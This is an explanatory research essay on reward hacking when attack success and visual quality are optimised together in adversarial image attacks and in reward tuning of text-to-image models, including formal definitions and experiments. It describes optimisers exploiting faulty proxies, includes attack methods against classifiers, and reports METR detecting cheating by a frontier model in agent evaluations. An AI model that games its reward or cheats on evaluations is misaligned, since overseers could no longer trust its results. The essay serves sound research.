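# Reward hacking when conflicting objectives are optimised together: attack success against visual quality, and the case for separating them

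## Two objectives for one image

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered so that a classifier (a program that assigns a label to a picture) mislabels it while a person sees no meaningful change. The two objectives, causing a wrong label and preserving the picture's appearance, conflict because the easiest way to make a classifier fail is to damage the picture. Painting over a photograph of a dog in flat grey, for example, hides the dog from both the classifier and people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a sanity check for experiments. Attacks should eventually reach 100% success as the permitted distortion grows, and if they don't, the experimenter has probably made a mistake.

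Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that combining attack success and visual quality in one weighted score often leads to reward hacking, where the optimiser raises its score by spoiling the image. They propose optimising similarity first and attack success afterwards, which they claim keeps the problem in check.

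### Adversarial images and why researchers make them

The usual definition expresses "no meaningful change" as a numerical limit. Given an original image x, an altered image x′ is adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is a small allowance. D is often the largest change to any single pixel. The definition assumes that a change within the allowance never alters what the picture shows.

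Security is the obvious reason to study such images, since someone may want to get a banned picture past a filter or make a self-driving car misread a road sign. Carlini and colleagues also give a statistical reason. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches for failures on purpose may find one quickly, so attacks measure the worst case in a way that random testing can't. There is also a scientific reason. Classifiers that are as accurate as people on ordinary photographs can drop to random guessing on altered ones, which suggests that they reach their answers very differently from people.

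Developers can also use adversarial images to repair a model, by adding them with their correct labels to the training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists this method, adversarial training, among the few defences that have held up, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. NIST also reports that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of running an optimiser. Some real attackers therefore accept visible damage to the picture, presumably because a phishing page can still work if it looks slightly wrong.

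An attacker who has full access to a classifier can compute its gradient, the direction in which to change each pixel so that the classifier's error grows fastest. Most attackers don't have that access, so they compute gradients on a surrogate classifier and hope that the resulting image also fools the classifiers they can't inspect. How well this works varies a lot. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, an older attack that alters texture had an attack success rate (the share of altered images that a classifier mislabels) of 99.0% on the surrogate and about 26% on average across nine other classifiers. The attack didn't cause all of that 26%, since the ten classifiers mislabel about 7% of the images even when they are unaltered. The attack objective is therefore already a stand-in, because the optimiser raises the error of one classifier while the attacker wants errors from others.

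Jiang and colleagues work on "unrestricted" adversarial images, which have no limit on pixel changes. An attack may shift colours, textures or parts of the background, so long as the result looks natural and still resembles the original. Without the pixel limit, the attacker loses a simple test of whether an image has stayed close enough to the original, and needs another way to score resemblance.

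### Diffusion models and reward tuning

Many recent unrestricted attacks use a diffusion model, a neural network that makes an image by removing noise in steps. To train one, developers take a picture, mix it with random noise and have the network predict the noise. The mixture is

noisy picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a runs from near 1 (almost clean) to near 0 (almost pure noise). The training loss is the squared difference between the real noise and the predicted noise. The network also receives a text prompt, so it learns which pictures go with which words.

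Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The program uses the network's prediction to estimate the clean picture, moves to a slightly less noisy version, and repeats, often for dozens of steps. Stable Diffusion, the model in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, runs these steps on a compressed code for the picture, called a latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. In flow-matching models, which are closely related, the network learns which direction to move to get from noise to a picture.

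An attacker can also run the generation steps backwards from an existing photograph to find a starting noise that nearly regenerates it. The attacker then changes that noise a little and generates again. In principle, this gives a natural-looking picture with a few altered details, whereas a pixel attack might leave visible speckle. But Jiang and colleagues show that even minor changes to the starting noise can produce a picture that no longer matches the original.

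Reward tuning means adjusting a generator so that its images get higher scores from some reward function. One approach is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey a popular version called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model makes a group of images for the same prompt, the reward function scores each one, and the training program converts each score into an advantage:

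advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four images score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update makes the denoising choices behind the last image more likely and those behind the first less likely. This needs only a number for each image, so almost anything can serve as the reward, including an object detector. The weakness is that the reward is available only when the image is complete. The standard method gives every denoising step the same credit, although early steps fix the overall layout and late ones fill in detail.

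The other approach sends gradients through the reward. If the reward function is itself a neural network, the program can work back through the denoising steps to calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the score, then adjust the weights to raise it. This is more efficient than trial and error. It may also make flaws in the reward easier to exploit, since the optimiser has direct access to the slope of the reward function. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this hypothesis to earlier work. The same calculation can produce an adversarial attack if it leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise of a single picture, with the surrogate classifier's error as the reward.

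### Scoring an image

Whether an image looks like the original and whether it looks good are different properties, and researchers measure them with different tools. A measure of the first, visual consistency, must take the original as an input.

The crudest such measure adds up pixel differences. It works badly because blurring a photograph changes each pixel only slightly, but a person notices at once. SSIM (structural similarity) instead compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and averages the results, with 1 for identical images. It is better at registering blur and lost texture, but it is also sensitive to alignment. *Dual-grid parameter choice method with application to image deblurring* (2025) reports that shifting copies of 230 photographs by less than a pixel was enough on its own to lower their SSIM scores considerably.

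LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a network built for image recognition and measures how far apart the internal activations are, so 0 means identical and lower is better. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) developed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, with a dataset of 484,000 human judgements. In the main task, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original. Distances between network activations matched their choices far better than SSIM did. But Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels to keep the judgements to low-level resemblance, so the judgements don't cover whether a whole scene still shows the same things.

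*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns that a high SSIM or a low LPIPS does not guarantee that the objects in a picture, or their positions, have survived. In the comparisons of *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025), both scores were also worse for noisy or blurry images, even though their composition was intact. A similarity score based on meaning can be computed with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, but in the same comparisons that score hardly changed when the picture was rotated by 90 degrees. LPIPS is also awkward for this use because it relies on the same general kind of network that the attack is trying to mislead.

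Human-preference scores instead estimate which image people would pick. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are both versions of CLIP trained further on human choices between generated images. For PickScore, users saw two images and clicked the one they preferred. HPSv2, the second version of HPS, draws on about 798,000 choices. According to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), HPS turns the image and the prompt into vectors and reports 100 times the cosine of the angle between them. Both scores predict human choices better than chance, but only modestly. On the newest test set in *HPSv3* (2025), PickScore predicted the human choice 65.6% of the time and HPSv2 65.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The HPSv3 model reached 76.9%, though its own developers built the benchmark.

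Neither score takes the original photograph as input, so neither can measure whether an altered image still resembles it. Both also reflect the tastes of the people whose choices they were trained on. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits and found that attractiveness correlated most strongly with both PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). An attack that makes a face more attractive could therefore raise the preference score while making the image look less like the person in the photograph.

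Aesthetic scores use even less information. The common LAION predictor feeds the image's CLIP vector into a small network trained on people's ratings. It uses neither an original image nor a prompt, so, as *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) notes, its score may fail to reflect whether the picture shows what someone asked for. Hong and colleagues tested HPS and the aesthetic score on 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults such as distorted objects. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, while the aesthetic score did so in only 84, which is worse than chance.

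### Putting two objectives into one score

An optimiser usually climbs one number, so two objectives need some rule for combining them. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

total = w₁ × attack + w₂ × similarity.

The weights determine how much similarity can be traded for a gain in attack score. With equal weights, any attack gain above 0.1 outweighs a 0.1 loss in similarity, no matter how poor the similarity already is.

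The Pareto front is the set of solutions at which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and defining it requires no weights. The table below shows four invented candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 on each objective, with higher scores being better.

| Candidate | Attack | Similarity | On the Pareto front? | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
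| Faint change | 0.10 | 0.95 | Yes | **0.61 (picked)** | 0.44 |
| Recoloured background | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added speckle | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Heavy blur | 0.95 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.44 | **0.61 (picked)** |

The speckled image is off the front because the recoloured one beats it on both objectives. The other three are on the front because no image beats any of them on both. An image on the front can still be unfit for its purpose. The heavy blur, for example, would be useless as an adversarial image because nobody would mistake it for the original. The two weightings differ only modestly, but the image with the faintest change scores best under one and the most damaged image scores best under the other, so the recoloured image is chosen under neither.

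Reward tuning often adds another term, the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which is a charge for moving a model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before tuning. The tuned model then maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the size of the charge and KL is the average, over images from the tuned model, of log(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model). If the two models give every image the same probability, KL is zero. Suppose instead that the reference model produces garish images 1% of the time, and the tuned model produces nothing else, with the same mix of images within that 1%. Each image is now 100 times as probable as before, so KL is log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1 the charge is 0.46, and going fully garish pays only if it raises the average reward by more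 than that.

Flow-GRPO, the method that brought GRPO to image generation, uses a KL penalty to restrain reward hacking, according to Hong and colleagues. The penalty is itself a weighted term, so someone still has to choose its weight, β. It also compares the trained model's whole range of outputs with the reference model's, so an image can be typical of the reference model's outputs and still look nothing like the photograph the attacker started from.

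## Reward hacking and a bad trade-off are different failures

An optimiser can produce a spoiled image with a high score because the score doesn't measure the damage, or because it measures the damage but gives it too little weight. Researchers often call both reward hacking, but changing the weights fixes only the second problem.

### When raising a proxy can do harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy reward (the score the optimiser works on) could lower the true reward (what the designer wants). They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reward tuning, the image generator is the policy.

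Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true one.

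Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for the kitchen if the plan skips it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Small errors in the amounts can be harmless too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

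The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. A policy that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a much higher true reward, 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes its total reward a weighted sum of those frequencies. If two rewards increase fastest in different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and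 random policies make such a change possible. Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible among them. With a finite list of policies, such a change may not be available, and Skalse and colleagues show that some imperfect but unhackable proxy then always exists.

Almost every imperfect reward is hackable, so calling a score hackable isn't much of a criticism. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. An optimiser may never find the policies that cause the trouble. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful.

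The definition also doesn't distinguish hacking from a bad trade-off. A score that includes every relevant quality but gives one of them the wrong weight is still hackable, because the wrong weight slightly changes the direction in which the score increases fastest.

### Comparing the result with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a more practical definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They think a definition should exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward gives terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking. They also want a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking merely because a better one was possible.

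Both definitions, of a proxy and of reward hacking, start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward tuning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

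One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests uses a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in normal driving. But cars optimised for the proxy block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,400. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic would not have shown that the correlation fails when cars do. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in their other four environments, including one where they tuned a language model.

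The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. With r at 0.8 and χ² at 1, the square root is 0.6, so any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. With χ² at 4, the proxy gain has to exceed 1.2.

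The χ² penalty is much larger than the KL penalty for outputs that used to be rare. In the earlier example of the generator that turns entirely garish, KL is about 4.6 and χ² is 99. But in the language-model test, the practical difference was small. The true reward was 16.37 for the base policy, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. Without any penalty, it fell to 9.16.

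Whether spoiling an adversarial image counts as reward hacking under this definition depends on the baseline. Suppose an image has value only if it fools the classifier and still looks like the original. An unaltered photograph usually doesn't fool the classifier, so it has no value, and a ruined image can't have less. Spoiling the image would therefore count as hacking only against a better baseline, such as a milder attack that sometimes succeeds.

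Whether optimising a quantity counts as reward hacking also depends on what someone wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. They took the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of simulation with the roles more or less reversed, so that health was the true reward and the proxy put the cost of insulin first. Neither health nor cost is a faulty reward in itself, since each can be what someone wants.

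Later definitions are looser. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some situation. That seems too broad, since a proxy that is 100 points too high everywhere would qualify even though it ranks every policy correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a process in which optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. The survey attributes this to compressing many qualities into one score, which means very different outputs can receive the same score, and a strong optimiser will find the ones that are easiest to produce.

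### Three faults in a score

The designer of a score may leave out a quality that matters, measure it badly, or measure it well but give it too little weight. An image attack scored only on classifier errors leaves out resemblance to the original image. If the designer adds a similarity measure that hardly changes when an object disappears, resemblance is included but measured badly. If the similarity measure is good but has a tiny weight, visible damage lowers the score by less than the extra classifier errors raise it, so the optimiser still produces damaged images.

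An invented example shows how differently these faults behave. Nine units of some resource have to be split over three attributes, and the true value of a split is the sum of the square roots:

true value = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 9.

Square roots give diminishing returns, so the best split is 3, 3 and 3, with a true value of 5.20. If the score multiplies each root by a weight, the best split under that score gives each attribute a share proportional to the square of its weight.

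To illustrate bad measurement, suppose the score uses a gauge reading for the third attribute, and one unit spent on tampering with the gauge raises the reading as much as two real units would. The table shows what the optimiser does under each score. The proxy column compares the score at the equal split with the score after optimisation.

| Score | Units for the three attributes | Proxy, before and after | True value |
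|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20, 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Third attribute missing | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 3.46, 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Third attribute read from the faulty gauge | 2.25, 2.25, 0 (and 4.5 on tampering) | 5.20, 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Third attribute at weight 0.25 | 4.36, 4.36, 0.27 | 3.90, 4.31 | 4.70 |

The faulty gauge does more damage than leaving the attribute out, because the optimiser wastes half the resource on tampering with the reading. Raising the gauge's weight makes things worse. At double weight, the optimiser spends 7.2 units on tampering and the true value drops to 1.90. At zero weight, the true value returns to 4.24, and no weight restores it to 5.20. When the attribute is missing, it has no weight to adjust, and changing the other two weights only makes the split between them less even.

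In the last row, the designer can restore the optimum by changing the weight from 0.25 to 1, so the fault is in the value of that weight and not in the use of weights. Some other problems, however, have balanced solutions that no choice of weights will select. The designer can also see what went wrong, because the third term of the score has fallen from 0.43 to 0.13. In the case of the missing attribute, the score has no such term to check, and in the case of the faulty gauge, the reading goes up.

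In the strict sense, reward hacking covers only the cases where a quality is missing from the score or badly measured. A low weight gives a bad trade-off, in which the optimiser improves two measured quantities but worsens a third. The optimiser followed the stated reward in every row of the table, so that doesn't distinguish the two failures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that reward hacking often means optimising the objective "exactly as specified". The failures differ in whether the score contains the information that someone would need to correct it.

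Most published definitions don't separate the two failures. In the last row, the proxy rises while the true value falls, so Skalse and colleagues' condition holds. With the equal split as the baseline, the result also falls below Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. Pan and colleagues list wrong weights among the sources of reward hacking. The narrower definition is still useful because someone who mistakes a faulty measure for a low weight will raise the weight and make the result worse.

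*AI Finds A Way* also describes cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has bugs that an agent can exploit, though it calls the boundary between these cases and faulty rewards fuzzy. Frontier systems currently have this problem. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

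### How much harm each fault does

Pan and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the distinction matters in practice. They built nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and trained agents of different sizes on them. They sorted the proxies into three types. A "misweighting" proxy has the right components but gives them the wrong relative importance. An "ontological" proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A "scope" proxy measures only part of the domain, such as traffic near one junction.

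The true reward dropped in one of the four misweighted cases, three of the four ontological cases and the single scope case. This weakly supports the idea that a low weight is the milder fault, because there are only nine cases and the researchers chose how wrong each weight should be. Their types also don't match the three faults exactly, since they classed a COVID proxy that ignores political cost as an ontological error, although it simply leaves a quality out. The misweighted Atari proxy, which they list as harmless when models get bigger, lowered the true reward when an agent trained on it for longer.

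There is also a theoretical reason for caution. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case where a slightly wrong reward leads to the worst possible outcome. An agent waits in a common state, passes through a state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward M, then returns to waiting. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full cycle takes about 102 steps on average. The best policy therefore averages a reward of (20 − 1) ÷ 102, or about 0.19, per step.

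Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1, only 5% of the goal's reward, for the intermediate step, because people value it as a means to the goal. The agent can stay at that step indefinitely and earn 1 per step under the proxy, compared with about 0.21 per step for going on to the goal. Its true reward is then −1 per step, and no policy can do worse. The proxy rewards something that nobody wants for its own sake, so the error isn't purely a wrong weight. But it shows that the size of an error in a reward is a poor guide to the size of the harm. In the nine-unit example, a wrong weight does limited harm because extreme splits score poorly under square roots, and many real objectives may not behave like that.

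### Why omitted qualities fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the missing-attribute case. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility strictly increases with each of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so lowering one attribute makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a minimum. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those J.

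They prove in their Theorem 1 that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the optimisation wouldn't have settled.

The theorem depends on the competition for resources, not on which attributes the designer omits or how much the person cares about them. If lowering an omitted attribute freed nothing useful, it wouldn't improve the optimiser's result. An image attack therefore fits the model only to the extent that giving up resemblance makes it easier to fool the classifier.

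The theorem also doesn't imply that the person ends up worse off, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Whether they do depends partly on the starting point. If the nine units start as 0.2, 0.2 and 8.6, the true value is 3.83, and an optimiser that ignores the third attribute raises it to 4.24.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation is certain to do harm eventually. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The loss can then be arbitrarily large. In the nine-unit example, the attributes can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and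 the community's well-being. When the proxy covered revenue and engagement, total utility rose at first and then fell. Using any other pair of attributes as the proxy also led to a loss eventually.

They derive two remedies, under some further assumptions about the shapes of U and C. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that a proxy that values the remaining attributes correctly can rise only if true utility does. For example, a starting split of 1, 4 and 4 has a true utility of 5.00. If the proxy omits the third attribute, an unrestricted optimiser moves everything to the first two and ends at 4.24. If the third has to stay at 4, the optimiser divides the other five units equally between the first two and reaches 5.16.

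The other remedy is for a person to keep updating the proxy. This doesn't work with every optimiser. One that destroys an omitted attribute for a negligible gain does harm immediately, so the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as a gain in the proxy requires. At each update, the person chooses the attributes where a unit of resource currently adds the most utility. Small steps are then sure to help until several attributes are equally valuable at the margin and there is no longer a clear choice.

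The two remedies reach the optimum only when combined. At each stage, the proxy covers the attribute where more resource would help most and the one where it would help least, while everything else stays fixed. For example, from the split of 2.5, 2.5 and 4, the optimiser would set the first and third attributes to 3.25 each. The true value would then be 5.19, and further rounds would bring it closer to 5.20.

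In practice, it is hard to hold many attributes fixed when nobody has listed them. For adversarial images, the original photograph provides the values to hold, but the attacker still needs a measure that detects every change a person would notice.

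## How image models exploit incomplete rewards

Text-to-image generators are useful for studying the effects of omitted attributes, because each commonly used reward covers only part of what makes a picture good. A good picture in this setting matches its prompt and looks plausible and attractive, and there is no original photograph to preserve.

### What training on one reward costs

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator, the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, under several rewards and compared the results. They used reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS, the human-preference score. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture. A third used ORM, a language model that accepts images and had been tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last combined HPS and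 Grounding DINO. During training, Hong and colleagues also scored the pictures with measures that weren't part of the reward.

Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the reward itself, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality, all fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the measures of correct objects and prompt match. Scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore and two broader measures did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

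Hong and colleagues call this mismatch a direct sign of reward hacking. Alone, it is weaker evidence, because HPS is itself a faulty proxy and a drop in HPS might only mean that the pictures became plainer. The pictures themselves are stronger evidence. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images with striking backgrounds and badly formed or misplaced objects. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around a central object, with less variety and realism, presumably because a detector finds an object more easily when there is little else in the picture. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked oversaturated.

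Malformed objects and bodies appeared in the pictures under every reward. Examples included tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably checks whether objects have a sensible structure.

Other groups have found similar losses. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator only on CLIP's score for how well a picture matches its prompt. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and another human-preference score, HP, by 4.4%. At step 100, the scores had barely changed, so a short run would have missed the conflict.

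Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, asked people to compare pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion 3 with pictures from versions of it trained with Flow-GRPO, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a second automatic score. When the reward was PickScore, raters found the trained versions' pictures more attractive but lower in image quality. When the reward was for legible text, the pictures matched their prompts better but looked worse.

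### Broken objects and the scores that miss them

To find out why the structural faults survived training, Hong and colleagues collected the 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures described earlier, each pair made from a single prompt. They gave a reward one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie. The table shows some of the results, including those for ArtifactReward, which they built for the purpose.

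| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracy but fail in different ways. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. It usually doesn't detect the fault, which makes structure a missing quality in the sense of the previous section. HPS never gave a tie, but its choices were close to random. The aesthetic score did worse than chance and behaves more like the faulty gauge, so optimising for it may encourage damage.

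One prompt was for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. The clean picture scored 0.329 on HPS and the faulty one 0.336, while Grounding DINO and ORM each gave the two pictures identical scores. Combining the three rewards with any positive weights would therefore have given the faulty picture a slightly higher score. ArtifactReward gave the clean picture 0.75 and the faulty one 0.27.

ArtifactReward is a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, with a carefully chosen question. The program asks whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts and reads off the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

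ArtifactReward = p(no) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no)).

A search program wrote the question. It started from a simple version, found labelled pictures that the model got wrong, had a language model criticise and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The search used only about 200 labelled pictures. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test pictures, so the 80% may be too high for new pictures.

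Training on the other rewards seems to have left structure poor without driving it to its minimum. ArtifactReward scores didn't rise meaningfully in any of the runs that left that reward out. On a separate benchmark of how faithfully pictures depict their subjects, the small model's score hardly changed: it was 0.764 before training, 0.757 after training on HPS and 0.783 after training on Grounding DINO. This is compatible with the theorem on omitted attributes. The theorem applies only if sacrificing the omitted quality helps to raise the score, and a chair doesn't need five legs for a detector to recognise it.

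### Adding the missing measure

Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. They tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rates how well pictures match the prompt and how realistic and attractive they are. They also repeated the experiment on a seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Rewards used in training | Match, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Match, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
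|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

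In the small model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour, and their other runs support this. When they added ArtifactReward to Grounding DINO, which doesn't reward vivid colour, the small model's aesthetic rating rose from 0.44 to 0.51. All the larger aesthetic losses occurred in runs that included HPS.

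The table also complicates the claim that HPS training is reward hacking. In the small model, HPS training improved all three ratings over the untuned generator, which isn't hacking if we take the untuned model as the baseline and GPT-4o as the judge. In the larger model, HPS training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly lowered prompt match. The larger model's pictures were better to begin with, so there was more room for them to get worse.

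Joint training on HPS and Grounding DINO also did well. In the larger model, it beat both single-reward runs on all three ratings, including aesthetics, which Grounding DINO doesn't measure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that combining two rewards into one score is itself the cause of hacking.

But adding rewards helps realism much more when one of them measures the missing quality. Hong and colleagues also trained the small model in the set-up of an earlier system, T2I-R1, which uses HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about pictures. Its realism rating was 0.49, compared with 0.48 for HPS and Grounding DINO alone and 0.58 for those two with ArtifactReward. T2I-R1 may differ from the other runs in more than its rewards, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the gap is large.

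All these figures rely on ratings from GPT-4o, which is a weakness because ArtifactReward also comes from a vision-language model and the two could miss the same flaws. If they do, GPT-4o would rate the results of training on ArtifactReward higher than people would.

Mao and colleagues addressed the same problem with reference pictures. For rewards such as the one for legible text, they used the score

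λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × similarity to a reference picture,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, CLIP measures the similarity, and another generator, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference pictures for each prompt. In human comparisons of attractiveness, the resulting pictures won 85.3% of the time against those from Flow-GRPO training on the text reward.

This is a weighted sum of a task score and a similarity score, the same form as the attack objective that Jiang and colleagues criticise. It apparently worked well here, probably because the two objectives mostly agree, since a good reference picture for the prompt also contains the right text. In an attack, however, the classifier labels the original photograph correctly, so moving the image back towards it usually undoes the attack.

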